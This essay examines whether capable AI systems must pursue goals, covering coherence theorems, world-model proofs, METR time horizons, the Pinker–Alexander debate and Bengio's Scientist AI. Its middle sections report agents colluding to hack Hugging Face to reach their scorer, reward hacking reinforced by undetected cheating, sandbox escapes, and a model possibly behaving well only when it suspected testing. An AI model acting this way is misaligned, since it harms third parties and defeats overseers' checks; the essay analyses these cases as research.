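Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their rough explanation, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the thing wants it. They conclude that any mind that is very effective at a nontrivial task is in some sense both predicting and steering.

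They illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they were probably sour. His failure at steering has corrupted his prediction. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a small sum to fetch the grapes, he has either wasted his energy jumping or missed out on grapes he wanted.

The theorem is about choices between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, sets out its four axioms:

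- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero and below 100.
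- *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than having Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can represent her as maximizing expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average.

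Suppose a woman values a concert at 10, dinner with a friend at 6, and an evening at home at 0. A gamble that gives her a 50% chance of the concert and otherwise leaves her at home has an average value of 5, so she will choose dinner. If the chance of the concert rises to 70%, the average rises to 7 and she will take the gamble.

The theorem isn't quite what Yudkowsky and Soares need. It takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't derive the agent's beliefs, as a later theorem by Leonard Savage does. The idea of inefficiency isn't part of the theorem either. It comes from separate arguments about "money pumps", which are sequences of trades that leave someone worse off by her own standards.

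More importantly, both theorems assume an agent that already prefers some things to others. They describe how those preferences fit together, but they don't show that anything has preferences. A program that prints the chance of rain never chooses between lotteries, so the axioms don't apply to it.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has made a related objection. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes it, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the fact that a system maximizes a utility function doesn't show that it has goals.

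A broken doorbell that buzzes at random illustrates the first step. We can invent a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of buzzes it makes and 0 to every other sequence. The doorbell maximizes this function, but nobody would say it was trying to do anything.

The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. According to Grace, an agent with conflicting preferences will sometimes undo its own work, which gives it a reason to make those preferences more consistent.

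That seems true of a system that already has some preferences and can change them, but it is hard to say how strong the pressure is. In a later list of counterarguments, Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, doesn't mind whether it gets bananas or oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than improvements, but doesn't know. Grace also points out that nobody has measured how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster, or how quickly the pressure would produce that much.

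A defender of the book can say that training creates the pressure. If developers reward an AI for results, they will penalize strategies that go round in circles, so the AI will come to act as though it had consistent goals. This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on the assumption that developers reward results to support a conclusion that the theorem was supposed to support. Developers who reward a system only for accurate forecasts of events it can't affect put no such pressure on it to have goals about what happens.

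Thornley attacks the axioms themselves, starting with completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. But she might well still have no preference. She would then have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness, and we couldn't represent her as maximizing expected utility.

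The usual objection is that such a person can be exploited. She starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, since she prefers neither. Then, for the same reason, she swaps the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer.

Thornley answers that she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against her preferences, so a very capable agent could have incomplete preferences without losing anything.

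A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that Yudkowsky means something looser: if an agent avoids a certain kind of self-defeating choice, we can view it as coherent in a corresponding way. This may be a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't affect Thornley's point, made with the egg and the album, that an agent can avoid self-defeating choices without satisfying completeness.

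Even if every capable system satisfied all four axioms, we wouldn't know whether to worry. When a forecaster picks the forecast with the highest expected log score, we can represent her as maximizing expected utility, with the score as her utility. This is true whether she is forecasting eclipses, which she can't affect, or making a forecast that starts a bank run, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

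### Whether good models make agents

A newer theorem connects steering to prediction. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, such as the possible positions of a robot in a warehouse. Each action has some probability of moving the robot from one state to another. A world model is a good approximation of all these probabilities. The agent, here the robot, can see the whole environment and get from any state to any other, and the environment's rules never change.

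A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", and the number of subgoals is its depth. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to a certain depth. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

The proof shows how to extract the model by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the robot pushes it. We offer the robot a choice between two goals, both of which involve pushing the door ten times. It succeeds at the first if the door opens more than r times, and at the second if the door opens r times or fewer. We design the task so that the robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen.

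If the door opens 70% of the time, it has about a 65% chance of opening more than six times out of ten, but only a 38% chance of opening more than seven times. A good robot will therefore choose the first goal when r is 6 and the second when r is 7. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the door opens roughly 70% of the time. The robot may never have represented this number explicitly, but the way it chooses must contain the information.

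The theorem also gives a limit on the error in each probability we extract:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability, n is the depth of the goals the agent can handle, measured in subgoals, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. An agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model. For example, if P is 50% and δ is 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals with 11 subgoals, 7.5 points with 101 subgoals, and 2.4 points with 1,001.

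Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The models they extracted became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

A second theorem shows that agents don't need a world model if they care only about what happens immediately after their next action. For example, to open a door right now, a robot only has to know which door is most likely to open, not how likely it is to open.

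*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model.

These results support part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. A machine that can steer well over long sequences of steps must also be able to predict, at least in the sense that its behaviour contains the information needed to predict. Chilson could easily accept this, since he says that steering requires more than prediction.

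The bridging premise depends on the converse, that anything with a very good predictive model must be a capable agent. Neither paper proves this, and as a strict claim it is false. If we printed the probability of every transition in the warehouse and put the pages in a filing cabinet, the cabinet would contain a perfect model of the warehouse but would take no action.

Richens and colleagues explain that planning uses a model and a goal to work out what to do, while their own method uses what an agent does and its goal to work out the model. In each case, you need two of the three to get the third. A model alone is therefore compatible with any goal or with none.

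The converse is more plausible in a weaker form, in which very good prediction doesn't make a system steer but makes it much easier for someone to build one that does. Richens and colleagues call an accurate world model a powerful tool because you can use it to find good plans for any well-defined objective without trying anything out in the world.

Turning a predictor into an agent can be harder than it sounds, because the person doing it has to supply a way to search for plans as well as a goal. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly how each move changes the board, but most of us still lose to Stockfish, which is far better at searching for a plan.

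Many researchers who build predictive models of the world want to use them for steering, so these models may soon be used for more than prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in building agents that learn how the world works and use this knowledge to guide their actions, including robots that handle many kinds of physical task.

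## Comparing the claims with how AI systems behave

The systems that companies build might both predict and steer, even if a superb predictor doesn't have to steer. In *Reason*, Chilson says that language models only predict. He calls them "sophisticated pattern-matching engines" with no goals and no ability to act, and he thinks engineers design the parts of AI agents that plan.

### Who writes the plan

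An AI agent usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, that runs the model in a loop. When the model writes a command, such as one to open a file, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again.

Engineers write the scaffold by hand, and in some early agents it also did much of the planning, for example by making the model list subtasks and then work through them in order. Chilson's description fits those agents fairly well. But the scaffold of a typical agent today contains no plan for repairing a particular program. The model writes the plan, detects when it has failed, and writes another, so you couldn't predict the agent's next step from the scaffold alone.

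Developers improve this planning by changing the model's weights. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then calculates a number for each attempt:

advantage = reward − average reward of all the attempts

Suppose the model tries eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

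An attempt may contain many thousands of tokens, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones mattered. Suppose that in both successful attempts the model ran the tests again after a first repair failed, while in most of the others it gave up at that point. The update will make the model a little more likely to try again after a failure, on this task and others. After enough updates, the model may have a general habit of persisting, although no engineer wrote a rule telling it to. If the model cheated in one of the successful attempts and the tests didn't catch it, the update will make cheating more likely too.

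So Chilson is wrong about agents that developers train in this way. Their ability to plan comes from training and is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Chilson trusts the planning parts of a system on the grounds that engineers can interpret them, so much of the reassurance he offers doesn't apply to these agents.

He is right that a language model still assigns a probability to each possible next token after this training, but the probabilities now have a different role. In pretraining, putting 90% on a word is a forecast that the writer used it, which can be checked against the text. When a trained agent puts 90% on the command that runs the tests, it is probably about to run them, and it isn't forecasting what some writer did. Calling both of these "prediction" uses the word in two senses.

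How a model can act depends on the tools and access it has. A model that only sends text to a reader can do little except influence that reader. The same model, with the same weights, can do much more once a scaffold lets it run code and use the internet.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how well agents carry out long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them much faster.

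The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year.

Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. Almost any project of that length goes wrong somewhere, so an agent that finishes one must notice mistakes and work around them. It is hard to see how a system could do this without working towards a goal, at least the one a user has given it.

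The exact figures depend a lot on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. A difference of a few weeks between two doubling times therefore doesn't mean much, but the growth is far too large to be explained by a change of tasks.

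A more important doubt is whether this skill is broad. *How to game the METR plot* objects that an earlier version of the measure had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity competitions or machine-learning projects, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. For example, an agent might write code that passes every test but that any sensible colleague would reject.

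Both points are reasons not to assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon could run a political campaign for 27 hours. But they don't support Chilson's argument, because if companies are making models better at long tasks by training them on long tasks, they are increasing the models' ability to steer.

METR measures capacity by giving an agent a task and checking whether the agent can finish it. This doesn't show what the agent would do if nobody gave it a task, or if its instructions stood in its way.

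### What Soares predicted

In 2023, AI was still bad at long projects and didn't seem to want anything. Soares argued in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that these were the same fact, because a system can't finish a long project unless it keeps returning to its goal after setbacks. He didn't conclude that the system would want what its developers intended.

Part of this is true by his definition of "wanting". If wanting just means getting around obstacles to reach a result, a system that is good at getting around obstacles will look as though it wants things. The part that could turn out false concerns what the system treats as an obstacle.

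A modest version of the prediction is that an agent that is good at long tasks will work around technical problems, such as a broken file or a failed test. A stronger version is that it will also work around rules, supervisors and attempts to switch it off. The modest version could be true without the stronger one, just as a builder can be very persistent about finishing a house without forging the safety inspector's signature. Developers would welcome an agent that fitted only the modest version, but the case for superintelligence risk needs something like the stronger one.

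### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test. OpenAI let three outside researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying what happened. They read messages the agents had sent one another and used AI tools to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

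OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. The instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, and according to the people who wrote the test, about 30–40% of the tasks could not be completed that way.

Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some found a place where they could leave messages for one another, and within a week about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

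Hardly any of them had a reason to care about Hugging Face itself. The investigators had AI tools label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. These were some of the results:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about, or get access to, the program that would score them | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get shared equipment or login details | 66 |
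| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

The attack is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no goals and cannot act, or with the claim that engineers craft the planning. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which delegated parts of their work. The agents developed their own conventions for claiming a job, calling a halt and vetoing a plan.

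The agents' behavior also looks a lot like instrumental convergence. They had many different tasks, but most came to seek the same few things, including information about the scorer and access to more computers. They also shared tools and discoveries that might be useful to any of them.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* says that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if we assume that machines will become conscious. But the investigators could explain what the July agents did by what the agents were trying to achieve, without knowing whether they were conscious, and Hugging Face would have had the same problem either way.

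The incident gives some support to the stronger version of Soares's prediction, because the agents treated rules as obstacles. They often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did hold back. One decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Another asked its peers whether it should email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering (trying to manipulate a person into helping). But the investigators found that ethical doubts rarely made much difference to what agents did.

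Other parts of the incident fit the book's account less well. MIRI argues that a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Yet some of these agents volunteered to end their runs, or to do something that might guarantee they failed their tasks, so the group could learn from the result. One had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

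An agent that expects to fail loses little by stopping, so instrumental reasoning can explain some of these sacrifices. It doesn't explain agents that gave up a real chance of success for the sake of their peers. Nobody had told them at the start to make such sacrifices, although they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents.

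The agents also badly misjudged how they would be scored. Early on, they found a way to cheat that would have given them all perfect scores, but they didn't rely on it because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did this, so hundreds of agents spent days on an elaborate campaign to solve a problem that didn't exist. They were much better at steering than at predicting, and they might have left Hugging Face alone if they had predicted more accurately.

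We should be careful about generalizing from this to other AI systems. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, which Wijk and colleagues call the "highly-persistent internal model". About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The impossible tasks also gave the agents an unusually strong reason to cheat.

The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check, after incidents like this one, whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Such a link would be good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's account, in which rewarding results makes a system pursue them in ways its makers don't want.

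Someone can accept all of this and still think that extinction is very unlikely. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan calls existential risk from AI made up, and puts it in the same category as a visit from hostile aliens. Yet he doesn't doubt that AI is capable, and has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. Overpowering humanity is much harder than breaking into one company's computers, and we can't tell from the July incident whether AI will ever be able to do it.

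### Skill without much persistence

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says OpenAI mostly gave it one prompt per problem. His *AI #189* reports that the results included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, and that the model used about three hours of computing per question on average.

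This is some of the most impressive intellectual work that any machine has done. The model took in a question and produced a manuscript, without needing money, allies or control over anything outside its own calculations. If a person had solved 90 famous problems, we would assume that she was extraordinarily determined and had probably neglected other parts of her life, but the model only had to keep working for an afternoon.

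Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the model was steering, because it had to choose which ideas to pursue and abandon the ones that failed. That's fair if steering includes choosing computations, but the danger comes from controlling outcomes in the world. The results show that a machine can be superb at choosing computations while doing very little to control what happens in the world.

But mathematics is an unusually easy place to separate them. A mathematician can make progress without running experiments or persuading anyone, whereas a machine that had to develop a drug or run a company would need to deal with the world. The manuscripts also don't show how the model would have behaved if it had been free to act and given an impossible problem, like many of those in July.

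In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tried to measure how fully models use their abilities. They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. They also tested each model on smaller parts of these tasks to estimate how well it could do on the whole task if it used all its abilities.

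Suppose a model has to find the tallest of several blocks using an unreliable ruler. When asked only to measure, it measures each block many times and gets accurate answers. It can also pick the largest number from a list. Together, these two abilities should let it find the tallest block about 95% of the time. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, because it measures each block once and guesses, then it isn't fully using its abilities to reach the goal.

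Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short in this way. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks but distinct from its performance, and prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. So in 2025 a model could be skilled without pursuing its goals very hard, which is evidence against treating skill and persistence as one variable. The results also count against Chilson, because the models did use their abilities to pursue goals, though not fully.

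These models were much worse at long tasks than current models. Soares might say he would expect this, since a model that lacks the persistence to measure a block twice won't finish a three-day project. It would be useful to know whether the gap has closed as time horizons have grown.

### Whether errors point in one direction

If a powerful AI is pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should consistently lead toward that goal. If its mistakes are more or less random, it may still do harm, but it is less likely to carry out a long plan against us.

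*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, tests which kind of mistake models make. It splits a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ when it tries the same thing again. The paper then defines:

incoherence = variance ÷ total error

Suppose that a table is 100 centimetres long, and three systems each estimate its length twice. If we measure error by squaring the distance from the truth, the results look like this:

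| Estimates | Error from bias | Error from variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 104 and 116 | 100 | 36 | 26% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The first system is reliably wrong, and the third is right on average but unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues found that, in all the tasks and frontier models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

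This is a problem for anyone who thinks that more capable systems automatically become more coherent. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has 50 units of error from bias and 50 from variance, and a larger one has 4 from bias and 16 from variance. The larger model's answers vary much less, but its incoherence is 80% rather than 50% because bias has fallen proportionally more than variance.

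The July agents also seem to have failed in a consistent way. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board while the attack was building up joined in, and nearly all of them were after the same information. This looks like bias rather than variance. But they weren't making 500 independent decisions, because they were reading each other's messages and one agent's bad idea could spread to the rest.

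### More skill and fewer broken rules

Anthropic has tested whether its models will ignore limits when they have the chance. It puts a model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and deliberately makes the sandbox weak. It then measures how often the model uses files or credentials from outside. Because the weakness lets the model get out, the test measures its disposition to do so.

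Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, but it went out of bounds less than a tenth as often.

This shouldn't have happened if skill at long tasks always brought a matching tendency to get around rules. The result suggests that developers can change what a model treats as an obstacle without making it worse at its work. Soares could accept this, because an agent that stays within its sandbox may still be extremely persistent there. But then skill brings persistence, and whether the agent also breaks rules depends on how developers train it.

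Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, a suspicion it voiced more often than other recent Claude models did. If so, it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Even at a rate of 3.1%, a system that attempts millions of tasks would have many chances to do something harmful.

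### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence brings agency with it

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Steven Pinker to a debate about AI risk, which began a long public argument between them. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate in front of an audience but defended his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

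Pinker objected that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that we can extrapolate from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He also thinks the scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter.

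Alexander replied that his argument depends only on the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If later models keep improving, they will eventually become more intelligent than us. They will overtake us at some things before others, but he expects them to do so eventually even at the things they are worst at.

Alexander mocks Pinker's objection by citing a 2017 spoof paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans. "Larger" supposedly makes no sense because a snake is longer than a person but not as tall. A cruise ship is larger than a person however we measure it, even though many other comparisons are borderline.

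This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. A machine that is better than us at everything scores higher however we add up the scores. But a machine could be more intelligent than us without having much agency, just as a cruise ship can be enormous with its engines off. Alexander's argument that more intelligent machines would be dangerous also needs their agency to grow along with their other abilities.

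He says that AI abilities rise together. According to him, the models that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and they are better at "fuzzy" skills such as agency, executive function and working over long periods. As evidence, he cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI scores.

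To find such a factor, researchers make a table of many models' scores on several tests and look for the single weighted total that best captures how the models differ. If scores on different tests had nothing to do with one another, no total would capture very much. With two tests on the same scale, the share that the best total explains is:

(1 + r) ÷ 2

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, assuming it isn't negative. If r is 0, the factor explains 50%, which is the least it can explain with two tests. If r is 0.6, it explains 80%. With eight equally correlated tests, r would have to be about 0.77 for the factor to explain 80%. So 80% means that a model that does well on one test will usually do well on the others, although the factor doesn't explain a fifth of the variation.

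*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also found that simpler tests, which didn't involve acting as an agent, could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents. This result helps Alexander more, because it is evidence that skill at steering rose along with other skills in the models companies were building.

Alexander also notes that psychologists have found something like a general factor of intelligence in rats, primates and birds. That supports his claim that mental abilities tend to correlate. But the finding can't show whether intelligence brings agency with it, because all these animals pursue food and mates, and we would need to compare them with an intelligent animal that didn't want anything.

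Some critics think the idea of an intelligence scale is a mistake. In an earlier exchange, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments about the general factor of intelligence in humans had led people to imagine one scale for every species and machine. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly objects to ranking AI models by stages such as preschooler and high-school student. Children pass through these stages in order, but that doesn't show that the stages are equal steps on a single scale.

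This is a fair objection to forecasts that extend a straight line through the grades to predict a date for superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to Alexander's main point, because a model can overtake us at one task after another even if no such line exists.

Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), on November 23. In the subtitle, he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Robbins (2026) wrote a satire in Ayn Rand's voice, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, in which Rand gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. She also asks of Alexander's smarter-than-human machines, "Smarter at what?"

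By then Pinker and Alexander disagreed less than it seemed. The Chinese report says that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become, and that he takes seriously the danger from AI agents without proper constraints. So he no longer seems to think of AI only as gadgets that wait for instructions. He and Alexander still disagree, largely about whether capable agents will want to dominate us and whether careful engineering can stop them.

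The single factor can't settle that, because tests of skill measure how well a model does what someone asks it to do. The factor also can't show that agency has to come with intelligence. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. A single factor would explain most of the variation in both, but a child who stops growing can still learn new words. Similarly, AI models may have become better at both understanding and acting because companies have trained them to do both. As long as companies keep doing that, Alexander is probably right to expect the two to rise together.

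## Asking whether understanding can be built without acting

Yoshua Bengio thinks developers could train an AI to understand the world without training it to act, and he has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to try it. Researchers were debating similar ideas long before there were chatbots, and most of the objections to his plan come from that debate.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed what he called "tool" AI. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, wouldn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). His example, which Chilson also uses, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, and shows the driver the best one. If she doesn't like it, she can ask for another.

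Karnofsky compared the instructions for a tool with those for an agent. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. He thought programmers could almost always have an AI display the action instead of carrying it out, even if the AI were far more intelligent than people. He also thought an AI that only displayed actions would have no reason to trick anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about.

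In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argues that a planning tool is simpler to describe in English than to build. It would need to work out what the user wants, model the world, search through far more plans than it could ever check, and explain its choice. Any of these could go wrong. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, for example, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible moves. And if developers scored a tool on what its users came to believe, it would choose explanations by their effect on people, which is already a kind of steering.

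Karnofsky's proposal also requires programmers to be able to separate calculating from executing. They can do that with Google Maps, but nobody can find and delete a line of code that makes a language model persistent, because its habits are spread through weights that nobody wrote. Taking away the model's tools limits what it can do but leaves those habits in place, so Bengio's proposal starts with the training.

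### The three pillars of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their alternative Scientist AI, after an idealized scientist who only wants to understand the world. They think agency rests on three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including by reasoning, and goal-directedness as preferring some outcomes to others and acting accordingly.

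Here are some rough ratings:

| | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | High, but only in chess | Moves on a board | High, for winning |
| Language model after pretraining only | Broad | Writing text | Low |
| Coding agent | Broad | Running code, often using the internet | High, at least for its task |
| Scientist AI, as planned | Broad and very high | Stating probabilities | None |

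Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. For example, a system with vast knowledge and no goals would have no reason to use it for anything in particular. They plan to remove both the goals and most of the affordances, in case one safeguard fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as a bet on architecture, in which a more capable system gives better explanations instead of taking more ambitious actions.

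Removing affordances is only partly reassuring. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, and say that she has no affordances. But the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir in nearly that condition, by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited letters. A system that can only answer questions could also have large effects if people acted on its answers, so safety depends mostly on removing the goals.

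Bengio and colleagues set a strict standard for having no goals, which their Scientist AI is supposed to meet. A forecaster trained with the ordinary log score meets it, but one whose score counts double for some outcomes doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. If her score counts double whenever it rains, she does best by saying 33%. The standard rules out even this very mild preference, which makes her exaggerate the chance of rain but gives her no reason to try to make it rain.

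### How Scientist AI would answer a question

In the 2025 design, a *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to give the probability of an answer.

Suppose the fish in a lake are dying. The world model generates two theories, that a factory is leaking chemicals or that hot weather has reduced the oxygen in the water. Hot weather is a more common cause, so it starts at 80% and the leak at 20%. We then learn that the fish in a nearby lake, which is just as hot, are healthy. This is 60% likely if the leak is the cause, but only 10% likely if the heat is. Multiplying each theory's starting probability by the probability of this news if the theory is true gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the leak and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the heat. The leak is now the more likely explanation, at 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08) = 60%.

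Someone then asks whether the fish will recover if the factory closes. Say that recovery is 90% likely if the factory caused the problem and 20% likely if the heat did. The inference machine averages over both theories:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

So its answer is 62%, although the leading theory alone would give 90%. This caution is useful for safety. If a drug is probably harmless but one plausible theory implies it is deadly, we want the answer to reflect that theory too.

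There are too many possible theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues want to train a neural network to propose them in proportion to their probability. If three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it should propose the least likely one about a tenth of the time. A network trained only to find the best theory might never propose it.

The same calculations can help people choose experiments. Suppose a test of the lake water comes out positive 95% of the time if there is a leak and 5% of the time if there isn't. If the probability of a leak is 60%, we have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the cause, and the test would remove about 0.69 bits of that uncertainty on average. Weighing the dead fish would remove none if both theories predict the same weights. Scientist AI would recommend testing the water, and people would decide whether to do it.

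A real system would have to learn mostly from text, which people write to persuade, entertain and deceive as well as to inform. LawZero wants to address this through *contextualization*, which means rewriting the training data to record who made each claim. "The Earth is flat" becomes something like "this website said in 2019 that the Earth is flat". The new sentence is true, and the system has to explain why the website said it. One possible explanation is that the Earth is flat, but others are much better.

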